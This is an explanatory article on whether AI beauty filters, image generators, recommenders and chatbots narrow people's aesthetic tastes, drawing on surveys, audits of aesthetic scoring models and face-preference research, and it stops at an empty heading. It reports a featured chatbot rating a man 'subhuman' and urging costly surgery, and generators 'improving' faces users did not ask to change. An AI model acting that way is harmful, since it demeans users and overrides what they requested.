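# AI aesthetic advice and the homogenization of human preferences

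## What AI aesthetic advice is, and what it would mean for tastes to narrow

AI aesthetic advice is any judgement or suggestion from an AI system about how something should look. Some is explicit, as when a user sends a chatbot a selfie and asks which haircut would suit them, or shows it two posters and asks which is better. A phone app can also give advice implicitly by slimming a jaw and brightening the skin, which presents the edited face as an improvement. The advice also covers clothes, rooms, logos and pictures, though faces get most of the attention.

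The worry about homogenization is that if very many people consult a few similar AI systems, they will come to like the same things. An aesthetic standard is what a person or group uses to judge good looks or good design. People have always picked up standards from magazines, films, hairdressers and older sisters. AI adds scale and intimacy, since one model can comment individually on the faces of millions of people who ask.

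### Four kinds of system

A beauty filter is software that automatically changes a face in a photo or video to make it more attractive. Someone about to post a selfie taps an effect and sees their own face with smoother skin, larger eyes or fuller lips. Tapping the effect is an implicit request to look better, and the filter's makers have already decided what "better" means.

Image generators and design tools propose new pictures, such as three logos for a bakery or a small living room done in green. They can also apply an aesthetic standard that nobody asked for. In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes making that request and getting back a picture that also had an "improved" face.

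A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees, usually by predicting clicks, viewing time or ratings. A person who searches a video app for "haircuts for a round face" gets a short ranked list out of many thousands of candidates, and the next day's feed may include more such videos without another search. The recommender doesn't create or edit the videos, so any influence it has comes from which ones it shows and which it leaves out.

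Chat assistants judge users' looks and suggest changes. Some run on multimodal models, general AI models that take images as well as text, so a user can attach a selfie and ask "what should I change?" *What does AI know about a 'glow-up'?* (Pitcher, 2025) describes a beauty creator named Anya who sent ChatGPT some photos with the instruction "Tell me what to do, no matter how crazy". Its suggestions ranged from retinols, pilates and spray tans to dental whitening, "baby botox" and "filler tweaks". Other users want milder advice. Hypebae's *Why Are People Suddenly Asking ChatGPT for Beauty Advice?* describes ready-made prompts, shared on TikTok, that are meant to find the makeup and hair that "suits you best".

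Some users ask AI to rate their looks rather than give advice. *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?* (Behounek, 2026) quotes Emily Hemendinger, a specialist in eating disorders and body image, as saying that people upload a picture and ask AI to "rate me really harshly". General chat models apparently aren't harsh by default. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they rank faces well but score them higher than human judges do. Specialised apps only rate, and The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes services that compare users' scores live and declare a winner while viewers mock the loser.

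These categories overlap. ChatGPT can criticise a selfie and then draw the corrected version, which makes it both an adviser and a generator. The distinction still matters for evidence, because an experiment on filters measures what happens when people see altered faces, and the result may not apply to a written opinion about someone's face. The systems also differ in how easily users can apply their own standards. A person can tell a chat assistant "I like my nose, leave it alone", but a filter with one setting doesn't allow this, and a recommender has to infer their preferences from behaviour.

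### How many people use them

There are few reliable estimates of how many people ask AI about their looks. The careful surveys cover broader topics, and the surveys on beauty come from companies that sell to the beauty industry.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Of all adults, 49% use chatbots, 24% use them to create or edit images or videos, and 20% use them for diet and fitness information, which is the survey's closest topic to appearance. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots.

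OpenAI's own figures don't count aesthetic advice separately either. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and that multimedia, its category for making, analysing and retrieving images and other media, reached 7.8% of messages and was the fastest-growing use. A selfie sent for criticism could well fall into that category, but so could a birthday card or a photograph of a broken boiler. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations by topic and found "practical guidance" among the three most common. That topic includes beauty, but the classification groups it with health, fitness and self-care.

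The trade figures are more direct but much harder to trust. Professional Beauty's *49% of people now get beauty recommendations from AI* (2026) takes its figure from a market report by NielsenIQ and the industry body CEW UK. The same percentage of American adults use a chatbot for any purpose. Differences between countries could explain this, but more likely the number describes beauty shoppers or counts much more than chatbot use. Skin Inc.'s *One in Three U.S. Women Are Already Using AI for Skincare* reports a survey of 1,238 women by Haut.AI, a company that sells AI skincare software. In the Pew survey, 47% of women use chatbots, so a third of all women would be about 70% of female chatbot users. Only 40% of chatbot users in that survey ask about diet and fitness, so the Haut.AI figure looks high unless it includes tools such as skin-scanning apps.

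Looksmaxxing is an online movement, mostly of boys and young men, who try to make themselves as physically attractive as possible. It grew out of forums for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and blame women's preferences for it. An independent developer built a customised version of ChatGPT called Looksmaxxing GPT, which rated photos and suggested improvements. It had more than 700,000 conversations, according to VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You'll Regret It*, which took the number from Business Insider. That count doesn't show how many people used the tool, or separate those who kept coming back from those who tried it once out of curiosity, but it does show that demand for this sort of verdict goes well beyond a few forums.

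The technology writer Molly White tested the bot and reports in *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to "subhuman" men* that OpenAI listed it sixth among its featured "Lifestyle" chatbots. The bot placed one man at 2.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point "PSL" scale, in a tier labelled "subhuman", and laid out at least eight procedures, with the facial surgery estimated at $50,000 to $200,000. OpenAI at first declined to act on reports about the bot, then removed it in June 2025. VICE spells PSL out as "Physical Sexual Attractiveness", while White traces it to the initials of three defunct forums, PUAhate, Sluthate and Lookism. The bot presented the aesthetic standard of a small and angry subculture to ordinary users as if it were a unit of measurement.

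Paid apps sell much the same service. Fortune (2024) reported that Umax, which runs partly on OpenAI's technology, rates jawlines, cheekbones and masculinity. It also reported the founder's unverified claim that the app was earning about $500,000 a month. Austria (2026), in *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, cited an estimate that Umax was downloaded 200,000 times in one month.

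These numbers don't include beauty filters or recommenders. Both are built into apps that people open for other reasons, so they probably reach more people than anything counted here.

### Alike, shifted or narrower

"AI is making everyone look the same" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often switch between them. The first is output homogenization, in which the things people make or post become more alike, whether or not their tastes have changed. The second is preference shift, a change in what a person likes, as opposed to what they are shown or choose. The third is narrowing, a decrease in how much tastes differ from person to person.

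Suppose five people's preferred lip fullness is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where higher numbers mean fuller lips. They all start using some AI system, and a year later a researcher asks them again.

| What happened | Preferences now | Average | Average gap between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone moved up by 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone moved halfway to 5 | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4 | 1 |
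| Everyone moved halfway to 3 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 3 | 1 |

If everyone moves up by 2, tastes shift a long way but the group stays exactly as varied as before. Tastes shift less on average when everyone moves halfway to 5, but the group loses half its variety. In the last row, tastes narrow but the average stays the same, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss the narrowing.

The arithmetic behind the table is fairly general. Let *x* be a person's old preference, *T* the target the system pulls them towards, and *w* the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The new preference is *x* + *w*(*T* − *x*). If *T* is the same for everybody, the gap between any two people shrinks to (1 − *w*) times what it was, so a pull of one half halves every gap. This holds whether the target is an unusual look or an ordinary one. If each person has a different target, the gaps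 need not shrink, and they can grow. For example, a recommender that shows people stronger versions of what they already like might move the five people further apart.

Output homogenization can happen without any of this. If the five keep their preferences at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 but all post selfies through a filter that sets lips to 4, their selfies will all show the same lips even though nobody's taste has changed. The filter may have only one setting, or 4 may get the most likes.

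This is why posted images, on their own, are poor evidence about taste. A large sample of selfies from before and after a filter came out can show that the pictures have converged. To learn about preferences, a researcher has to test people without the AI system, for example by showing them all the same unretouched face and asking them to set a slider for lip fullness where they like it best. Real-world choices are ambiguous for a similar reason. Someone who picks a 4 from a menu that runs from 4 to 6 may still prefer a 2, and a patient who asks a surgeon for an "AI face" may like that face or may only believe that other people do.

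To tell a shift from a narrowing, researchers need each person's slider settings from before and after using the system. They also need a comparison group that did not use it, because fashions in lips change anyway. This group supplies the no-AI baseline, meaning how people's preferences would have developed without the system. If the non-users also went from 1–5 to 3–7, fashion caused the change. Measuring people again some weeks after they stop using the system would separate a lasting change from the passing effect of whatever they saw last.

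A study can misjudge whether tastes have narrowed in two ways that are easy to miss. First, its scale may be too short. If the slider stops at 5, people whose true preferences are now 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 will answer 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and a pure shift will look like a narrowing. Second, it may look at only one country. If people in one country prefer 1, 2 and 3, people in another prefer 5, 6 and 7, and some years later both groups prefer 3, 4 and 5, a study of either country alone would find a shift but no narrowing, because tastes within each country vary as much as before. But the difference between the countries would have disappeared, which is the loss that matters to anyone who fears that AI is spreading one culture's idea of beauty.

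Some researchers and critics think that AI systems push many people towards one standard of good looks and good design, whatever those people liked before. Others think that the systems mostly serve tastes people already have, and that those tastes would have developed in much the same way without AI. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values they ought to serve. The alignment question here is which of a person's preferences a system should serve when it helps to form them.

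## The view that AI spreads a single standard of beauty

The best-known version of this view is older than AI image generators. *The Age of Instagram Face* (Tolentino, 2019), a New Yorker essay, described "a single, cyborgian face" spreading among professionally beautiful women. The face had poreless skin, plump, high cheekbones, catlike eyes, a small nose and full lips. The makeup artist Colby Smith told Tolentino that it combined South Asian brows, African-American lips and a Caucasian nose.

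Tolentino's explanation begins with people noticing which pictures get more likes on a phone screen. They can use Snapchat's filters and the editing app FaceTune to bring their selfies closer to that look, and then change their faces to match with fillers, which cost much less than surgery and last six months to a year. In Beverly Hills, Tolentino showed a celebrity surgeon a Snapchat-filtered selfie. He reshaped a new photo of her in FaceTune until it matched, then told her which procedures would produce the result. Another surgeon suggested exactly the same changes.

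These anecdotes come from a few interviews in Los Angeles's plastic-surgery district, so they can't show how far tastes have converged elsewhere. One interviewee, Jason Diamond, a surgeon who practises in several countries, partly disagreed, saying that preferences differ by region and that no one template works for every face. He also said that about 30% of patients bring in a photo of Kim Kardashian or someone like her.

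In 2026 Tolentino gave AI a larger part in her argument in a second New Yorker essay. In an NPR interview, Michigan Public's *In pursuit of 'Instagram face'* (2026), she said that when people ask AI for a picture of a beautiful woman, they get women who are almost all white, thin and young but have the mixed features of Instagram Face. She attributes this to models having learned from faces on Instagram. The look has also spread from celebrities to the general population, who can now buy it "at your local strip mall".

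Boing Boing's *The new invisible facelift moves the face like a Halloween mask* (2026) reports that 57% of surgeons in one survey were seeing more patients under 30, and that people under 20 had nearly 50,000 treatments with Botox or fillers in 2024, according to the American Society of Plastic Surgeons. So more young people are altering their faces, though these figures don't show that they want the same face. An essayist in the New Statesman (2026) thinks the era of Instagram Face is already over. If so, a shared standard can change within a few years, and people may converge on each new version.

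### From a few raters to everyone's taste

Tolentino says little about how an AI system acquires an aesthetic standard. That explanation comes from research on image generators, and with it the full argument has six steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A small or unrepresentative group of people rate images, and their ratings train a scoring model | Below |
| Developers use the scores to choose training images and to steer generators | Below |
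| The resulting systems show people a narrower range of looks than people themselves like | "Are filters and AI ratings narrower than human taste?" |
| Seeing those looks changes what people find normal or attractive | "Does seeing altered faces change what people find attractive?" |
| People make and post similar images, and later models learn from them | "Do AI design tools make people's work more alike?" |
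| People click on the same looks, and recommenders learn to show more of them | "Do recommenders change tastes or only choices?" |

The chain forms a feedback loop, in which a system learns from behaviour that its own earlier output helped to produce. Even a weak influence might therefore matter. If each round moves everyone a fraction *w* of the way towards one shared target, then after *n* rounds the gap between any two people is (1 − *w*)ⁿ of its original size. At *w* = 5%, ten rounds reduce the gap to about 60% of what it was, and people might not notice a change in any single round.

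That calculation assumes that everyone faces the same target and that nothing restores their differences between rounds. Friends, subcultures and boredom with a look might all restore them. As for the target, Practical Dermatology's *AI Beauty Tools May Favor Narrower Facial Aesthetic Standards* (2026) describes a review suggesting that independent AI models may converge on one narrow, often westernised type of face. The argument also fails if any one of its steps fails. For example, a badly biased scoring model has no effect on taste if people see the resulting pictures and still like what they liked before.

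### How an aesthetic scoring model works

An aesthetic scoring model learns from human ratings to predict how appealing people will find an image. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, built a widely used one, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. He also founded LAION, a non-profit that compiles free datasets for AI developers, including LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web.

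Schuhmann (2022) explains the method in *LAION-Aesthetics*. People rate images by answering "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same numerical form, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small model learns to predict the rating from the embedding. This model can then score any picture with very little computation, including billions that no person has rated. Schuhmann's first version learned from only 5,000 rated images, all AI-generated.

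When several people have rated an image, the predictor learns their average rating, which doesn't show how much they disagreed. Suppose five of ten raters give one picture 10 and the other five give it 2, so it averages 6. All ten give a second picture 7. A developer who keeps only images that score 6.5 or more will keep the second picture and drop the first, even though half the raters love it.

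One of the two main ways developers use such scores is to choose training images. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained partly on images with an estimated aesthetic score above 5.0. LAION also released subsets at several score thresholds, from about 1.2 billion images at 4.5 and above to about 625,000 at 6.5 and above.

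The other use of a scoring model is as a reward model, which supplies the training signal for a generator. The generator makes some images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. This pushes the generator towards whatever scores highest, even if few real images look like that, whereas selection only changes the examples it learns from.

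It's hard to tell how much LAION's predictor has influenced today's generators, because companies have become secretive about their training data. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Filter*, a documentation page for developers who prepare image datasets, still offers the predictor as a ready-made filter.

### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined which images the predictor scores highly, then used public documents, code and an unlisted YouTube video to trace how Schuhmann made it.

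The current version was trained on 428,632 images. About 60% were photographs from an English-language photography contest site, whose members had rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the remaining 6% were rated by 18 volunteers. Schuhmann chose the model's design "just from visual inspection" and used his own taste to decide how to combine the three datasets.

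The claim that "a few people" set the standard is only partly right. The contest photographs had about 210 ratings each, so no one person could have changed their averages much. But the other 40% of the images typically had a single rating, and the 50 most active AI enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of their group's ratings. LAION called the data limited and sought more from users of the Stable Horde, a volunteer image-generation service.

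The raters' backgrounds probably matter more than their number. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the raters were mainly English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. Nobody surveyed them, so this is a reasonable inference from the contest site's language and the documentation for the AI-generated pictures. Contest members also judged each photo against a theme, and photos on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor treats these scores as general measures of appeal, so it may have learned to give gloomy subjects lower scores.

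### What it favours and drops

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern western art, to see what kinds of images it scores highly. They used 6.5 as the threshold for a high score because computer vision researchers commonly do. Only 177 of the museum's images reached it.

| Images | Number scored | Number at 6.5 or above |
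|---|---|---|
| WikiArt: Edouard Cortès (Paris street scenes) | 214 | 208 |
| WikiArt: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| WikiArt: Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |
| Museum: European paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
| Museum: Asian art | 30,597 | 60 |
| Museum: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |
| Museum: Islamic art | 13,054 | 0 |
| Museum: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 0 |

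Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" in these results, meaning that the predictor scores the world's art by white, western tastes. The table is stronger evidence of a preference for realistic, flat pictures than of a preference for Western art. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score of any department in the museum, below Islamic and Egyptian art, and Japanese woodblock prints account for 60 of the 177 top images. The low-scoring departments hold many statues, pots and other objects, so the comparison mixes culture with medium. Comparing Persian miniatures with European paintings would be a fairer test. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the effect of medium and say the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism.

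Researchers compared the words in captions of high-scoring images with the words in the whole LAION-Aesthetics collection. They used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word appears in high-scoring captions and how often it would be expected to appear there by chance. Of the identity terms they tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected, with "gay" in 102 captions and "non-binary" in none. But words for Asian and African communities had higher values than words for Europeans, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white.

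An image filter that favours pictures of women could still favour women who look very different from one another. The audit didn't measure lips or noses, so it provides only indirect evidence about facial beauty.

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images of people from flattering, unflattering and neutral descriptions, and 60 women and non-binary people in the UK rated 1,200 of them. The raters placed 86.5% of the people shown in the three lightest of six skin types and judged 74% to be between 18 and 34. Because only some of the descriptions were flattering, these figures mostly show what kind of people the generators draw by default.

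Dinkar and colleagues also expected the generators to fail to produce "ugly" features, but that test was inconclusive. Images generated from unflattering descriptions of women matched their prompts best. Some failures were still suggestive, such as a request for a woman with narrow lips that arguably produced larger lips every time.

Aesthetic scoring may not be the cause of the light skin either. In the first Stable Diffusion's model card on Hugging Face, its developers acknowledged that "white and western cultures are often set as the default", which they linked to training on images with mainly English captions. A generator could default to light skin simply because its training images came from a narrow part of the web.

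### Asking for an ugly picture

If scoring imposes a standard, the clearest sign would be a generator that beautifies a picture after the user has asked it not to. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up this conflict in *Position*, a paper against what they call universal aesthetic alignment.

They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that raters usually score low, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Each generator made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. An AI judge then decided which image fitted the rewritten prompt better. It agreed well with human raters (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is an easy test, since only one of the images came from a prompt that asked for the flaws, and that image had to fit only slightly better to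 count as a success.

When asked for an unattractive image, DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux with extra training on an aesthetic reward model, failed about 64% of the time, producing an image that fitted the request no better than its ordinary one. Guo and colleagues also compared three aesthetically tuned generators with their base models. Tuning significantly lowered success rates for DanceFlux and Playground, but not for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Google's Nano Banana, a far more widely used product, did much better than DanceFlux. Its images lost 9.4 points on a common aesthetic score when the prompt asked for flaws, while DanceFlux's lost only 1.1. Strong beautification therefore results from particular training choices, and developers can avoid it.

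The reward models did worse than the generators' mixed record might suggest. Guo and colleagues gave each model the rewritten prompt and both images, then checked whether it scored the faithful image higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Model | Scored the faithful image higher |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91% |
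| BLIP (no preference training) | 97% |

CLIP and BLIP, which only measure how well an image matches a text, scored high, and several of the reward models are built on them. This suggests that preference training caused the failures more than any difficulty in understanding the prompts. Results were similar for emotions. Given a prompt describing an angry face, HPSv3 chose the angry version of a picture over a happy version of the same picture 19% of the time. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15.

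HPSv3's training data helps explain this. Annotators had to agree closely with professional artists before they could take part, and the developers kept only image pairs with over 95% agreement among annotators. This removes the cases where people's tastes differ, so a model trained on the data can't learn about those differences.

Few people ask for bad lighting, so the experiment is a stress test and only weak evidence of how often ordinary requests go wrong. But it helps explain milder cases, such as when Smith asked for a dog to be added to a photo and also got an "improved" face. Guo and colleagues also suggest that users who keep getting beautified pictures will adapt to the model's taste, which they call "reversed alignment". Their experiments tested only machines, so they provide no evidence that this happens.

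### The comparison with writing

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, expects AI to make images more alike, as it has done with prose. NYU VIDA's *VIDA Faculty Member Julia Stoyanovich Quoted by InStyle on AI* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everybody's using ChatGPT to write, so everybody's text is similar". She thinks beauty and originality are lost as a result.

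The comparison with writing concerns output homogenization. Someone can let ChatGPT write all their emails and still prefer strange, difficult novels. The argument that similar pictures lead to similar tastes depends on face adaptation (a change in what looks normal or attractive after viewing altered faces) or some other effect of exposure, which the comparison can't establish.

### The need for a default

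Developers can reply that a generator given the prompt "a woman in a café" must give her some face, and that a face most people like seems a sensible choice. Developers also need some way to discard poor images, and LAION says images below its threshold are of limited use for training image generators.

Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They think a system may reasonably follow general preferences until a user asks for something else, and should then do what the user asked. They also argue, with good evidence, that complying doesn't make ordinary pictures worse, since Nano Banana and GPT-Image can produce both conventional and deliberately unattractive images.

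But their solution mostly helps people who already know what they want and can describe it, such as someone who asks for motion blur and sickly green light. Homogenization would more likely happen through people who type "make me look better" and accept the system's defaults. Even a system that obeys every explicit instruction could still push all of them in the same direction.

Taylor and colleagues propose a more basic change: replacing the single aesthetic score with several descriptive ones, so that developers would measure photorealism or a particular visual style without calling it quality. The photography dataset behind LAION's predictor already includes labels for 14 styles, such as motion blur and long exposure. Developers could then say which tastes their models serve, as Tencent did with Hunyuan-DiT, a generator it designed to handle Chinese visual elements better. Users could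 choose among models on that basis.

AI companies compete by claiming that their model is the best, and Taylor and colleagues expect them to resist admitting that different models suit different people. Each additional standard of beauty would also need its own raters, and LAION struggled to find enough for one. Taylor and colleagues also warn that including more images of marginalised groups in training data can expose the people pictured to further harm, such as sexual deepfakes.

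Giving each culture its own standard would only partly prevent narrowing. A "Korean" or "Nigerian" beauty score is still an average, so it leaves out Koreans or Nigerians with unusual tastes, as a universal score would. If everyone followed their own country's score, tastes within each country could become more alike even if the differences between countries survived.

A personal score, trained on each user's own choices, would avoid averaging across people. But it would need many choices from each user, and new users would still have to start from a default. If users chose among pictures that an AI system had generated or selected, the score would reflect tastes that the system may have helped to form.

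## The view that AI serves tastes people already have

The opposing view is that AI systems mostly give people looks they would have liked anyway. If most people already prefer smooth skin, a filter that smooths skin follows that taste but didn't create it. Supporters can point out that people agreed about which faces were attractive long before software could judge them, and that outside influences such as class and fashion have always shaped taste. They can add that AI, unlike a magazine, can learn what each individual likes.

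### How much taste people share

To measure agreement, psychologists have people rate the same pictures, then split the variation in the ratings by source. Suppose Anna and Ben each rate two faces from 1 to 7. If both give the first face 6 and the second 3, the difference comes from the faces and counts as shared taste. If Anna gives 6 and 3 while Ben gives 3 and 6, the faces tie on average and the disagreement is private taste. If Ben gives every face a point less than Anna does, he may be harder to please, or he may just use the scale differently. Everyone has to rate the pictures twice, because researchers can't tell private taste from a passing mood with a single rating.

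The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced this method for faces in 2006. The private share is *P* / (*P* + *S*), where *P* is the variance due to private taste and *S* is the variance due to shared taste. A second version also counts differences in overall generosity, like Ben's, as private taste.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings, then rated them again a week later. About half rated them by their own taste, and the others guessed what people in general would like.

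| Private share of taste | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by own taste | 36–44% | 74–79% |
| Guessing what others like | 27–33% | 68–73% |

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a study by a company that sells beauty advice, credits Hönekopp with the common estimate that taste in faces is 60% shared and 40% private, but Leder and colleagues describe his result as an equal split. Medical News Today also reports about 50% agreement, from an online test by the psychologists Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer that drew over 35,000 visitors. The split depends partly on the pictures, because people agree more about a set that mixes plain and strikingly handsome faces than about one in which everybody is fairly good-looking.

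The women who guessed other people's taste in faces gave average ratings for each face that tracked the other group's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.64 for the paintings). So people know the common aesthetic standard for faces without AI advice. Hönekopp's paper came out four years before Instagram, so selfie apps can't have caused the agreement he found. Older media might have, though. Students in one city have seen many of the same films and advertisements, so a taste they share isn't necessarily innate.

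### Average faces

Some of the agreement seems to come from a liking for average faces, whose shape is close to the middle of the population. In 1990 the psychologists Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman blended photographs into composite faces, and people found the composites more attractive than most of the original faces. Blending also smooths the skin and makes a face more symmetrical, but according to *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures*, averageness still matters after researchers control for both.

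Rhodes's 2006 review, *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, pointed to preferences that appear early in development and to agreement across cultures. *Congruence in European and Asian perception of Vietnamese facial attractiveness* (2023) reported that Czech and Vietnamese raters largely agreed on which Vietnamese faces were attractive and preferred the more average ones.

The evidence that symmetry makes faces attractive is weaker than commonly believed. In *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the faces in 100 unaltered photographs of white men and women, which 400 people had rated. Averageness predicted attractiveness, but symmetry had no significant effect once they accounted for averageness. Even the effect of averageness was small, with a face one standard deviation more distinctive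 scoring about a quarter of a point lower on a seven-point scale.

A preference for average faces doesn't explain Instagram Face either, since plump lips and catlike eyes aren't average. In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* (2021), Zhan, Liu and colleagues had 40 white western European men and 40 Chinese men each rate 1,950 computer-generated faces of women, then worked out which features raised each man's ratings. In both groups the attractive features lay more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average face. The Europeans liked pouting mouths and darker, redder skin, while the Chinese men liked high nose bridges, pointed chins and lighter skin. Individual differences mattered about as much as group preferences.

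Some standards differ far more than that. Grandas and colleagues cite the Aka of central Africa, who find square teeth ugly and often shave their teeth into points. An AI system that served the tastes people already have would need more than one standard of facial beauty.

### What could happen to the private 40%

Critics of AI advice can accept all of this, including that people already like smooth skin without AI persuading them to. They worry about the 40% of taste on which people differ, because a fairly modest influence toward shared preferences could remove most of that difference.

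Suppose the ratings of a set of faces have 60 units of shared variance and 40 of private variance, and everyone's rating of each face then moves halfway towards the group's average for it. Each person's difference from the average halves, and because variance depends on squared differences, private variance falls to a quarter of its original 40 units, or 10. The average rating of each face doesn't change, so shared variance stays at 60 units and the private share of the total drops from 40% to about 14%.

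Private taste also seems to depend heavily on experience. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) cites two twin studies that put the heritability of individual face preferences at 22% and 30%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. In Psychologie Aktuell's *Is beauty really in the eye of the beholder*, Germine says that the experiences that matter are mostly specific to each person and may include friends, peers and "social and popular media".

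If people's tastes differ because their experiences differ, a shared adviser might make their tastes more alike. The twin studies can't confirm this, because they trace where existing differences came from and don't test what happens when everyone starts seeing the same images.

People might not notice a loss of variety in tastes. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, found four pictures that divided raters, including a bull terrier and some tacos, and four that most people thought middling, including a farm and a bookshop. All eight averaged between 3.5 and 4 out of 7. A new group of about 50 people rated the pictures and then estimated the average and the spread of their own ratings. They estimated the average well but could not judge the spread. A change in the spread of a whole society's tastes would presumably be even harder to notice.

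Researchers could track the private share directly by showing the same photographs to similar groups every few years. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, but the two existing papers allow a crude comparison. For women judging men, the two versions of the private share were 37% and 53% in Hönekopp's paper, and 36% and 44% in the paper by Leder and colleagues ten years later. The first version hardly changed, although Instagram arrived in between. But the women and the photographs were different, and beauty filters only became common at the very end of that decade.

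### Class, fashion and experience

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people's tastes come largely from their social class. His book *Distinction* (1979) drew on surveys of more than 1,200 people in 1960s France about their furniture, food, music and much else. One question asked which subjects could make a beautiful photograph. People with little schooling tended to choose a sunset or a first communion, while highly educated people were more willing to accept tree bark or cabbages.

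Bourdieu argued that upbringing and schooling train people in habits of perception and judgement, which he called a habitus. Because these habits form early, the tastes they produce feel spontaneous. These tastes also bring status, because someone who can talk about the beauty of a cabbage shows that they had the education and leisure to learn how. When a taste spreads too widely, it no longer sets high-status people apart, and they move on to something else.

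On this account, people have no untouched personal taste for AI to corrupt. Without AI, a 15-year-old choosing a haircut would still like whatever classmates, parents and advertisements had taught them to like.

Bourdieu's account also suggests that homogenization may limit itself, and China provides an example. *Facial AI* (Hillenbrand and Cao, 2026) cites counts in which between 87% and 96% of the most popular female livestreaming hosts had "internet celebrity face", a look with a pointed chin, double eyelids and a high-bridged nose. Apps and surgery made the look easy to get, and people online began to mock the women who had it as products of an assembly line. In 2018, TechNode's *Meitu faces up to natural look* reported that some Chinese consumers had turned to a more "sophisticated" and natural style. This is roughly what Bourdieu would have predicted, although a natural look can also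 become uniform.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), arguing that what looks like a change of taste usually isn't one. In one of their examples, a person's enjoyment of music depends on the time spent listening and on "music capital", the skill and familiarity that come from past listening. As this capital grows, each hour of music gives more enjoyment, and the person listens more. They seem to have developed a taste for music, but they value musical enjoyment, relative to everything else, the same as before. Stigler and Becker similarly explained fashion as a constant desire for social distinction, which different clothes satisfy at different times.

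On this view, someone who comes to love strong eyebrows after a year of an assistant's makeup advice may simply have learned how eyebrows can improve the look of a face, and the assistant helped them get something they already wanted.

Almost any change can be redescribed this way, which makes the theory hard to test. The theory also doesn't settle whether AI changes what people like in the ordinary sense. If a person set the lip slider at 2 last year and sets it at 4 now, their preference has shifted in that sense, however an economist explains the change.

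### One source for everyone

Stigler and Becker assumed that underlying tastes are stable and much the same from person to person. Differences in what people choose must then come from differences in their circumstances, such as income, prices and past experience. If everyone got their experience from one source, many of those differences would disappear. So although the theory seems to make AI harmless, it implies that a shared adviser would make people's likes more similar, even if their underlying tastes never changed.

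The older influences on taste were numerous and conflicting. Bourdieu's professors and shopkeepers read different newspapers and sat in different living rooms, but today both can ask the same chatbot about a sofa. Grandas and colleagues found that most of the leading models agree strongly about faces, so switching to a rival chatbot might not help much. Bourdieu's mechanism may also work more slowly when advice is private. People can avoid a look once they see it everywhere, but someone told that a softer fringe would suit them doesn't know how many others have been told the same.

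How much this matters depends on whether AI replaces the older influences or adds to them. A teenager who asks a chatbot about a haircut will probably still hear from a sister and several classmates. Most people in a country once watched the same few television channels without all developing the same taste in clothes. But television presenters never looked at a viewer's face and suggested changes, and people may give more weight to such personal advice.

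### Learning each person's taste

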